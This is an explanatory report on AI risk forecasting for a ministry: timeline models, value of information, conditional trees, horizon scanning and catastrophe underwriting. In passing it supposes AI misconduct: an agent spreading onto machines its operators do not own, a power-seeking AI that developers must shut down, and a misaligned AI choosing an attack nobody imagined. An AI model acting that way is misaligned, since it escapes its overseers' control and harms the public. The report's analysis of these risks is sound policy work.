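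In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original models with a single one. Its main inputs are a leading company's computing power, its human researchers, and the speed at which AI improves at coding and at "research taste", meaning skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. The model combines hardware and better algorithms into "effective compute", and estimates how much of it each milestone requires. Two of these milestones are the Automated Coder, which can replace all of a company's human programmers, and the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace its human researchers as well. As AI takes over more of the research, progress speeds up, so the next milestone arrives sooner.

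The authors placed the first milestone by extrapolating the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, such as 80 per cent. The authors favoured a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. They reasoned that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite.

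The choice of trend moved the forecast date more than almost any other. When Kokotajlo switched to an ordinary exponential trend and kept the other inputs fixed, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought the exponential forecast back to 2030.

The December model also gave much later dates than the one published in April 2025. With Lifland's median inputs and a superexponential trend, the old model had put a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. The authors attributed about two of the five years to a smaller boost from AI before the milestone. Updated parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the inclusion of computing power for experiments accounted for about a year each. Some of these changes corrected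 mistakes in the old model, which had ignored diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated the help from early AI.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. It shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and cut the time horizon that the milestone requires from three years to one. When a reader asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland still differed, the AI Futures Project listed the doubling time first, at 4 months for one and 4.5 for the other.

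By August 2026 the authors had concluded that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to place the milestone, AI company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate:

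months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. They give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. The table changes one input at a time to other values the authors discuss.

| Change | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
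| Uplift today of 4, from a staff survey at Anthropic | 13 |
| Uplift today of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, estimated from Anthropic's surveys | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 |

The required uplift, which nobody has yet observed, matters least because it enters through a logarithm. Today's uplift matters most, and the evidence on it conflicts. Using both survey figures shortens the wait to 9 months. The AI Futures Project suspects that staff overestimate their gains, but a constant exaggeration would change only the level of uplift, not the doubling time.

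All three ways of placing the milestone gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simplified model's result before setting his own values for uplift.

In November, METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had a chance of under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive distribution.

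They responded by keeping only the model runs that matched the new figure, much as scenario discovery keeps only the failures. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these runs was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a lower speed-up in May 2026, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They all now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

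This revision is sensitive to its main input. METR would not have been surprised by any rate of progress from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24 to 2.6. The low end is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind the largest recent change in the forecast.

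The takeoff model's results depend most on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes more or less time than the last. In the April 2025 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The December median was 1.2 times, counting only improvements in research taste. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take about 3 months in the first case and 26 in the second. The full model narrows this gap because computing power grows too. Doublings still got faster in about 38 per cent of the December simulations. Kokotajlo thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about the parameters.

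### Criticisms and replies

The first detailed critique, titotal's (2025) *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, argued that the forecasters had not justified their superexponential curve. Lifland checked the article for errors before publication and had already released a revised model, which titotal thought met some of the objections but not most of them. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another critic, described running the published code with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replied that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. In December the forecasters kept the curve as their default but let users replace it, and their own test found that the choice of curve changed the forecast by five years.

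Others doubted the data. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that METR's tasks are unrealistic, because a computer can score them automatically and mistakes in most of them carry no penalty. Witkin also objected that METR's human comparison group was small and biased. Kokotajlo had acknowledged some flaws in the method but guessed that they made little practical difference. The later shift towards uplift made the model depend less on METR's tasks but more on figures that are harder to measure.

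In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the curves with records of AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. From June to October, the length of task that AI at OpenAI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. In a second essay, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR's findings at Anthropic point the other way, but they measure the pace of progress at a different company, so both results could be right.

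Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift stood at only 17 per cent of the prediction, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the higher average. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The choice of which measures to average was therefore another assumption that changed the result.

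Another check is to build a second model with a different structure. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It predicts that more than 99 per cent of AI research will be automated in late 2032, without requiring fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. The precise date depends heavily on which model is right, but both models support the broader conclusion that present trends lead to extremely powerful AI within about a decade.

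### What the analysis can miss

A sensitivity analysis covers only the values its author thinks of trying. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and how fast companies would acquire it, which gave a date around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error in that date mainly to one input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200 per cent. She had based her figure mostly on a paper about an old image-recognition task, where the easy improvements had already been made. With hardware growing 3.6 times a year, closing a millionfold gap takes about nine years at Cotra's rate and six at the real one. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

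Sensitivity analysis also cannot test factors that a model leaves out. Epoch AI warns that GATE, its model of AI and the economy, assumes that only more computation and better algorithms improve AI. The AI Futures Model does not represent shortages of training data separately, and it omits AI's effect on chip production. Lifland adjusts for such gaps by hand. In December 2025, his adjustments moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, a change as large as many that the model itself produces.

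Government action is another such factor. Since August 2026, the authors' forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as technology allows, so a ministry cannot learn from them how much its own rules would delay it. The ministry could get part of the answer by changing the amount of computing power in the model, which is how the authors now estimate the effect of policies that restrict computing power.

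An input can also change the outcome greatly without changing the decision. In the ministry's cost table, raising the cost of no action under loss of control from 100 to 1,000 increases that option's average cost from 32.5 to 257.5, but the choice stays the same because no action was already the worst option on average. Raising the cost of safeguards in the same future from 60 to just over 80 changes the choice to strict limits, which then have the lower average cost.

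The arrival date of a Superhuman AI Researcher affects only some decisions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 below 50 per cent, while the AI Futures Project considers 2027 likely. He argues that a good plan should work whether it comes then or later. The ministry's incident reporting line would work in both cases, so officials can set it up without settling the date. The doubling time of coding uplift matters a great deal when deciding on a law that takes three years to pass, because the law would not work in both cases.

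## Value of information: what is worth learning before deciding

Before the ministry pays for research on the doubling time of coding uplift, it should ask how much the answer would improve its decisions. Ronald Howard, an American decision analyst, gave this quantity its usual definition in *Information Value Theory* (1966). His example was a builder bidding for a contract, who wonders how much to pay a spy for the lowest rival bid. The value of a fact is the expected result of deciding after learning it, minus the expected result of the best decision available now. If a is an option, s is the true state of the world and V(a, s) is the result, then

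value of perfect information = E[max over a of V(a, s)] − max over a of E[V(a, s)]

where E is the average over all states, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term the decision maker sees the state and then picks the best option for it. In the second, one option has to serve for every state.

### A perfect answer and an imperfect test

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents a crisis that would otherwise cost 100. If the crisis has probability p, doing nothing costs 100p on average, so the ministry should install the safeguard when p is above 10 per cent. If it could first learn whether the crisis was coming, it would pay the 10 only when necessary, or 10p on average. If the ministry puts the chance at 5 per cent, learning this first cuts its expected cost from 5 to 0.5, so the information is worth 4.5.

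Research seldom gives perfect answers. Suppose a test raises an alarm before 80 per cent of crises, but raises one 10 per cent of the time when no crisis is coming. If the probability of a crisis is 5 per cent, the ministry will see an alarm with probability 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135. If it installs the safeguard only after an alarm, it pays 1.35 on average for safeguards and 1 for the crises that the test misses. The total is 2.35 instead of 5, so the test is worth 2.65.

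| Probability of crisis | Best choice now | Value of a perfect answer | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5% | Do nothing | 4.5 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Either | 9 | 6.3 |
| 30% | Install the safeguard | 7 | 0.9 |

The officials at 5 and 30 per cent disagree about the safeguard, but both would pay a good deal for a perfect answer. The official at 5 per cent might learn that a crisis is coming, and the official at 30 per cent might avoid a needless expense. The official at 0.1 per cent is almost sure that the answer would confirm the present choice.

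The imperfect test is worth much less to the official when the initial chance of a crisis is 30 per cent. If it raises no alarm, the chance is still 8.7 per cent, so going without the safeguard saves very little. When the initial chance is 0.1 per cent, even an alarm raises it only to 0.8 per cent, and the official would ignore it. The lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, state the general rule: information that doesn't change the decision is worth nothing, and imperfect information is never worth more than a perfect answer.

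These figures also assume that people make the best decision once they have the answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the value of information as the most that someone with a flawed decision rule can gain from it. If the official at 0.1 per cent installed the safeguard after every alarm, the expected cost would rise from 0.1 to 1.03.

The calculation needs a probability, which is hard to estimate for catastrophic AI risks because of the deep uncertainty described in the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). But a range is often enough. If the test costs 2, it is worth buying for anyone who puts the chance of a crisis between about 4 and 26 per cent, so officials can agree to commission it even if they disagree about the safeguard.

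The ministry can also use its earlier cost table to compare the value of answering different questions. If the four futures are equally likely, the best choice now is targeted safeguards, at an average cost of 21.25. Knowing which future is coming would cut the average to 10, so that knowledge is worth 11.25. Learning only whether people will lose control is worth 10. Learning only whether automation will be fast, which is closer to what timeline models try to estimate, is worth 6.25, and learning only whether AI will plateau is worth 2.5. If the ministry already knew that the future would be either steady progress or fast automation under control, finding out which would be worth nothing, because targeted safeguards cost the least in both.

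### What an exercise reveals

Participants in a scenario exercise rarely calculate the value of information, but their questions to the facilitator show which facts they think they need. RAND's players, for example, asked who was behind the cyberattack. The facilitator can write down each question and ask what the group would advise under each possible answer. The facilitator can then drop any question whose answer wouldn't change the advice, however interesting it is, and keep those on which the advice depends.

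Other forks appear only when several groups play the same script. If one group recommends shutting down data centres and another recommends waiting, the facilitator can go back through their discussions to find the assumption they differed on, which neither group may have noticed making.

Military planners had a similar problem during the Cold War. In *A Value for Information*, a paper the CIA released in 1996, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or the exact number of interceptors that could shoot missiles down. The answer affected which intelligence systems to buy. Oldham proposed a way to measure the value of such facts, and began the paper with the war games that planners used.

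Asking experts for the forks in advance would be easier, but a study of language models gives some reason for caution. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a sub-question on which a model's separate attempts at a problem disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. The researchers had models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, many times each, then compared the cruxes the models named beforehand with those found by setting finished forecasts side by side.

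The two lists overlapped less than if the researchers had shuffled the cruxes between them at random. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for instance, a model named free-throw shooting as a possible crux. One of the cruxes that emerged was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Reading a single forecast afterwards helped, but many cruxes were still missing from it. In the basketball games, five forecasts revealed 61 per cent of the cruxes that nine did, and the total was still growing at nine. On the Metaculus events, the total levelled off at about five cruxes.

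Unlike repeated samples from one model, people around a table can question one another. Still, the result is a reason to run the same script with several groups rather than run it once and ask participants what mattered.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a more systematic way to find questions worth answering. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Every interview began with the "ultimate question" of how likely AI is to cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

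The interviewer then asked for events that the interviewee thought at least 10 per cent likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated this for two later dates, which produced a chain of increasingly strong warnings. Interviewees knew they would receive $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

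The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions. For example, one expert had imagined AI preventing many people from controlling their own lives in some administrative domain. One way to meet the conditions of the finished question was for AI systems to prevent at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

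Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these answers, and those of colleagues standing in for the experts, to cut the list to 13, including two popular Metaculus questions for comparison. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, and eleven experts answered some of them. For every question, respondents estimated the probability of the event and the risk of extinction if it happened.

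The score measures how much the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty, expressed as entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at a probability of 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100. If an event has probability q, and a person's estimate of extinction risk would move from p to p₁ if it happened and to p₀ if it did not, then

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

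The researchers divided this by H(p), the most that anyone could learn, to get a percentage of the maximum.

One superforecaster put extinction risk at 0.1 per cent and the chance of the lockout at 0.5 per cent. The forecaster would have raised the extinction estimate to 10 per cent if the lockout happened, and the estimate would fall to about 0.05 per cent if it didn't. Learning the outcome therefore reduces expected entropy from 0.0114 to 0.0085 bits, which is 25 per cent of the maximum possible reduction. The table gives average scores for some of the questions.

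| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting or movement (by 2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive, power-seeking AI (by 2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap (by 2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
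| No AGI exists that passes tests of alignment (by 2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test (by 2030; popular question) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (by 2040; popular question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

By the superforecasters' scores, the interview questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the popular questions were not written to be informative about extinction.

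The rankings of individual questions are much weaker evidence. The lockout question's 3.55 per cent comes mostly from the one superforecaster, and the other seven averaged about 0.5. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant. The stand-ins for the experts were also poor judges of what the experts would value. A question about AI buying goods on its own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

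Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who took part also roughly quadrupled their starting estimates of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues note that many respondents at first gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their other answers, and that there is little evidence on whether anyone can forecast accurately over such long periods. They hope to survey participants again as questions resolve from 2030, to see whether people change their minds as they said they would. Anyone can forecast on the ultimate question and four of the most informative indicators in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

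The score also differs from Howard's measure because it counts changes of belief whether or not they affect a decision. In the safeguard example, suppose an official at 30 per cent expects an answer to move the estimate to 15 or 45 with equal chance. The answer scores 9 per cent of the maximum but has no value for the decision, since the official would install the safeguard either way. A second official, at 9 per cent, expects an answer to move the estimate to 4 or 14 with equal chance. That answer scores only 5 per cent, yet it saves 2 on average because it can change the choice. A ministry using conditional trees would therefore also need to ask what it would do differently if each event happened.

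### Choosing a signpost

Suppose the players in an exercise on the spreading agent disagree about identity checks at cloud companies. One group wants them immediately, and another thinks they are useless because the agent will steal computing power. The ministry can turn this disagreement into a research question about whether current agents can take over enough poorly protected machines to run a copy of themselves. A testing team could study that within months.

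It can also turn the fork into a signpost, such as "a national cybersecurity agency confirms, before the end of 2027, that an AI agent is running on machines its operators neither own nor rent". If that happens, the ministry brings in the emergency shutdown agreements it has already drafted. Without that planned response, the signpost would be a prediction with no action tied to it.

The wording of a question matters as much as its subject. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure of information to 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, language models read recent news and proposed an event in the next 30 days that should shift the odds. The researchers then compared market prices in the 24 hours before and after the event resolved.

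One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model proposed the event that police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another that a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved sharply when police arrested two people, so the first event scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already adjusted, and the second event scored 0.002 bits. A signpost that depends on official confirmation may therefore come too late to be very informative, and the ministry's example has this weakness. Reports from data centre operators would come sooner but would produce more false alarms.

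Choosing well is difficult even with good information. The best model's events averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models reliably beat the random choice. More capable models scored higher, so newer models may do better. Many of the events GPT-5.4 proposed were public announcements or statements of intent, which moved prices but did little to help other forecasters predict the outcome. This is a reason to prefer signposts based on what organisations do.

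A signpost also needs a fair chance of going either way. The interviewers in the conditional trees study noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and the question writers sometimes lowered thresholds to make the events more likely. The best signposts are informative whether or not they occur. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its debates between sceptics and people concerned about AI, gives the example of whether independent evaluators will find, by 2030, that AI has dangerous abilities such as replicating itself. Finding such abilities would worry the sceptics more, because they wanted real demonstrations more than theory, while finding none would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have progressed for years without them.

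People must also agree on what the event would mean. The experts' average estimate of extinction risk rose by half when they assumed there would be no aligned AGI by 2070, but the superforecasters' estimate fell. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all. Asking separately whether AGI exists and whether it is aligned would remove that ambiguity.

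### When learning does not help

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators who wait for sufficient evidence about AI may get it only when intervention has become more expensive or less effective. Suppose a crisis costs a ministry 60 if it has waited for a perfect answer, for an emergency response and some unavoidable damage. The official at 5 per cent still gains by waiting, with an expected cost of 3 instead of 5, because they would not have installed the safeguard anyway. The official at 30 per cent would face an expected cost of 18 instead of 10, and should act now. Waiting makes sense for that official only if the late response keeps the cost of a crisis below about 33.

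One way around this is to start gathering evidence before anyone needs it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recommends rules about process, which help governments and researchers identify and study risks and so lay a foundation for later decisions. The ministry's incident reporting line is a small example.

Learning can also increase the danger. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, includes among its open questions how to handle "information hazards", harms that come from spreading true information. Testing whether an agent can replicate itself may involve building one that can, and publishing the method may help others do the same. If publication adds a 1 per cent chance of a separate crisis with a loss of 100, which the safeguard would not stop, the expected loss is 1. After subtracting that loss, the official at 5 per cent still gains 3.5 from a perfect answer,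 while the official at 0.1 per cent loses 0.91.

The rule that information never has negative value holds for one decision maker acting alone. It can fail when others react, and *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that information can have negative value in almost any game unless the ways the game may change are restricted. For example, suppose a crisis will strike one of two countries, each equally likely. The victim would lose 100, but with a joint response each country would lose 30. Before they know which one it will strike, each expects to lose 50, so both gain from a binding pact to respond jointly. If they learn the victim from a public forecast before signing, the other country has no reason to sign. Judged before the forecast, each country's expected loss therefore rises from 30 to 50, even though the forecast is correct.

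Sometimes the answer would not change what the ministry does, because it has no affordable response. If the safeguard cost 100, as much as the crisis, a perfect warning would be worth nothing. To the official who puts the chance of a crisis at 5 per cent, the warning would be worth 2.5 if the safeguard cost 50 and 4.5 if it cost 10. Preparing cheaper responses therefore also makes the ministry's warnings more valuable.

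## Horizon scanning: finding dangers that are not yet on the list

The ministry could put a value on a warning about spreading agents only because somebody had already described such agents. Its regret table likewise has no column for a future that nobody has thought of. Horizon scanning is the search for these futures. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, defines it as a search for weak early signals of issues that are absent from current research or exist only at its margins.

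Monitoring signposts and forecasting differ from horizon scanning because both need an event that somebody has already named. Some expert surveys resemble scans but start from a finished list. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (more than a million deaths, for example, or over $100 billion in losses) if nobody adds new safeguards. These ratings help a ministry decide where to spend money first. But the 24 risks came from a review of 74 existing frameworks, so the survey could not reveal a danger that all of those frameworks had missed.

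### How an expert panel scans

Many scans adapt the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous answers, see one another's reasoning and then answer again. In the scan reported in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), 38 experts each began by submitting two to five issues that seemed novel, plausible and important. The organisers asked for specific developments rather than whole fields. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, which reports a 2017 scan, explains that a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" contains many narrower ones and usually outscores them. After the organisers of the 2020 scan merged duplicates, 83 issues remained.

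The experts then privately gave each issue a different score from 0 to 1,000 and noted whether they had heard of it before. To make the scores comparable, the organisers subtracted each expert's average from their scores and divided the results by that expert's standard deviation. An expert who gives three issues 900, 800 and 700 and one who gives them 300, 200 and 100 both end up with 1, 0 and −1, so a generous marker has no more influence than a harsh one. The 41 issues with the highest averages went on to a workshop.

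These scores combine plausibility, novelty and impact, so the top issue is not necessarily the greatest danger. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, a well-known issue scored 1 no matter how serious it was, and only a little-known issue that would probably have large effects could score 1,000.

Twenty-five of Kemp's experts attended the workshop. At least two "cynics" had researched each issue beforehand, and the person who had proposed it kept quiet until three others had spoken. After about ten minutes of discussion, everyone scored the issue again anonymously. The organisers did not ask for consensus. The 20 highest-scoring issues made up the final list, and 11 of them had ranked outside the top 20 before the discussion. Kemp and colleagues credit the discussion with changing people's minds, but the rankings may also have shifted partly because 13 experts who scored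 in the first round missed the workshop.

The organisers had also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues. Four of their nine proposals reached the final list, compared with about one expected from two ordinary participants. Even so, on average, 69 per cent of the experts had already heard of each issue on the final list. A scan like this mostly spreads what some specialists know to people who don't, and it cannot find a danger that none of its participants has thought of.

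Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, used the same method to study how armed forces might use AI to enhance soldiers. Their panel expected problems within five years in training people to act on AI advice, such as teaching an officer what to do when told there is a "59% chance of attack". In five to ten years, it expected soldiers to face pressure to accept enhancements, and after ten years, it expected brain implants that an enemy could hack. Some participants first assumed that a human would always make the final decision, but dropped that assumption for tasks such as logistics.

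The table compares these two scans with the latest annual scan in conservation, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026). One issue on its list was how appetite-suppressing drugs might change land use, a link that specialists in either subject could easily miss.

| Scan | Experts | Issues collected | Issues discussed | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
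| Bioengineering (Kemp and colleagues) | 38 | 83 | 41 | 20 |
| Military AI and enhancement (Hereth and colleagues) | 33 | 62 | 12 or 20 | 12 |
| Conservation (Sutherland and colleagues) | 26 | 96 | 35 | 15 |

Hereth and colleagues give the number of issues discussed as 20 in their introduction but 12 in their methods. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that scans still lack standard reporting guidance. Publication delay is a more serious problem for AI. The military panel met in June 2022, but its results appeared in December 2025, when most of its "within five years" period had passed.

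Software can scan faster than a panel of experts, and *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* credits automated searches of online text with wider and more systematic coverage. But these searches depend on well-chosen keywords, and a new issue may not have any yet. Experts can also draw on knowledge that nobody has put online.

### Events that nobody has described

A scan usually produces a list of issues without estimating how likely or costly each one is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process that would add these estimates. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate the probability and cost of each.

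An analyst can assign probabilities only to outcomes described well enough to tell apart. Doctors testing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs to treat, so they only have to learn how often the drug causes it. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but not their odds. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with advanced AI, people cannot list all the events either. A ministry could still assign a probability of, say, 10 per cent to "something else", but nobody could estimate the harm it would do or prepare for it.

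Relying on historical records makes this worse. The writer Nassim Taleb uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the belief that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. A town that believes this builds its flood wall only as high as the worst flood on record.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into three classes: those people have observed, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined, which they label *solus Deus scit* ("God alone knows"). Writing a story about an unimagined event moves it to the imagined class, and if the event happens, it moves to the observed class. Their model assumes that nobody forgets a story and that every story records all the detail an underwriter needs, so no event moves back.

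### Pricing an imaginary attack

The US government's terrorism insurance programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from events that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb scatters radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specifies the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods under the plume. Insurers estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The Treasury sets a new scenario every year, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026), and larger insurers are among those that must respond.

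The Atlanta exercise covers how much insurers would lose but not how likely the attack is. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both. In their procedure, an agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a story and sends it to the underwriters. The agency then combines their estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result, and writes the next story.

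Each story is a chain of events with named actors, who may be people, machines or nature. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a poison and spreads it on the New York subway. The most useful stories include at least one step where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, a monitoring system could alert the security services when a user asks the model for such a poison. Underwriters can then price the risk with and without the safeguard to give a ministry a rough estimate of what the safeguard is worth.

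The detail that helps underwriters estimate losses makes it harder to estimate probability. The chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero, so an underwriter has to price a whole class of similar attacks. Somebody must decide where each class ends, or the underwriter will count the same danger twice when two stories involve poison on trains. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the classes must not overlap, but they don't specify which details define a class.

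### The loss model

Carpenter and colleagues take the core of their model from insurance. If N catastrophes have happened by time t and the i-th one costs Zᵢ, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Let λ be the average number of catastrophes a year and ξ their average cost. The expected loss per year is then λ × ξ. The full model, a type of Lévy process, also includes a steady trend and small random changes, but these do not affect the comparison because speculation teaches nobody anything about them. The "process-knowable risk estimate" adds the observed and imagined classes:

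expected yearly loss = λ_observed × ξ_observed + λ_imagined × ξ_imagined

Suppose the records show two AI disasters in ten years with an average cost of $3 billion, or $0.6 billion a year. The underwriters judge that an imagined catastrophe would happen once a century and cost $200 billion, which adds $2 billion a year and makes $2.6 billion in total. An analyst who doesn't take part in organised speculation will still pick up some share π of the imagined risk, perhaps from the news. If π is a quarter, that analyst's estimate is 0.6 + 0.5 = $1.1 billion, and the shortfall is

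(1 − π) × λ_imagined × ξ_imagined = 0.75 × 2 = $1.5 billion

The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. If every imagined catastrophe costs exactly $200 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss from them is $20 billion, but the analyst would calculate $10 billion. Both figures leave out unimagined catastrophes.

Carpenter and colleagues derive these two shortfalls. They also show that organised speculation helps most at the beginning, and less if other analysts improve on their own. For any one type of risk, they find that there is a best round at which to stop speculating, when another story would no longer be worth producing. But the process as a whole might never end as long as new types of risk keep appearing.

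The main result follows almost directly from the set-up, because leaving out part of a sum gives a smaller total. The result compares the analyst's estimate with the underwriters' estimate rather than with the true risk, and it assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If the imagined catastrophe would really happen once in a thousand years, the true expected loss from the two classes is $0.8 billion a year. The analyst who ignored most of the story is then wrong by $0.3 billion, and the speculators by $1.8 billion.

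Carpenter and colleagues call this danger "hyperanxiety", and it is their main reason for keeping writers and underwriters independent. Writers are meant to produce gripping catastrophes, and someone who has just written one is badly placed to judge it unlikely. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can treat the story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. In the model, this works if their frequency estimates fall fast enough as the stories become more extreme.

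The paper assumes, without testing it, that underwriters will behave this way. Underwriters learn to price house fires from thousands of claims, but they would get no such feedback on imaginary AI disasters. The two groups may not stay independent either, since in the proposed process they learn from each other's work in every round. There is a wider dispute about whether anyone should put numbers on such events at all.

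The model also treats catastrophes as independent, but one newly discovered software flaw could set off a series of attacks. An AI system with bad goals might read the published stories and choose something that nobody had imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, which would make it harder to pool knowledge. They also worry that people who have speculated a lot may underestimate how much they have missed. Their paper reports no trial on AI, and they say the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it.

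### The catalogue of loss-of-control scenarios

Anyone scanning for AI dangers also needs to know which scenarios other people have already written. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments. It found 40 passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause harm and that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost.

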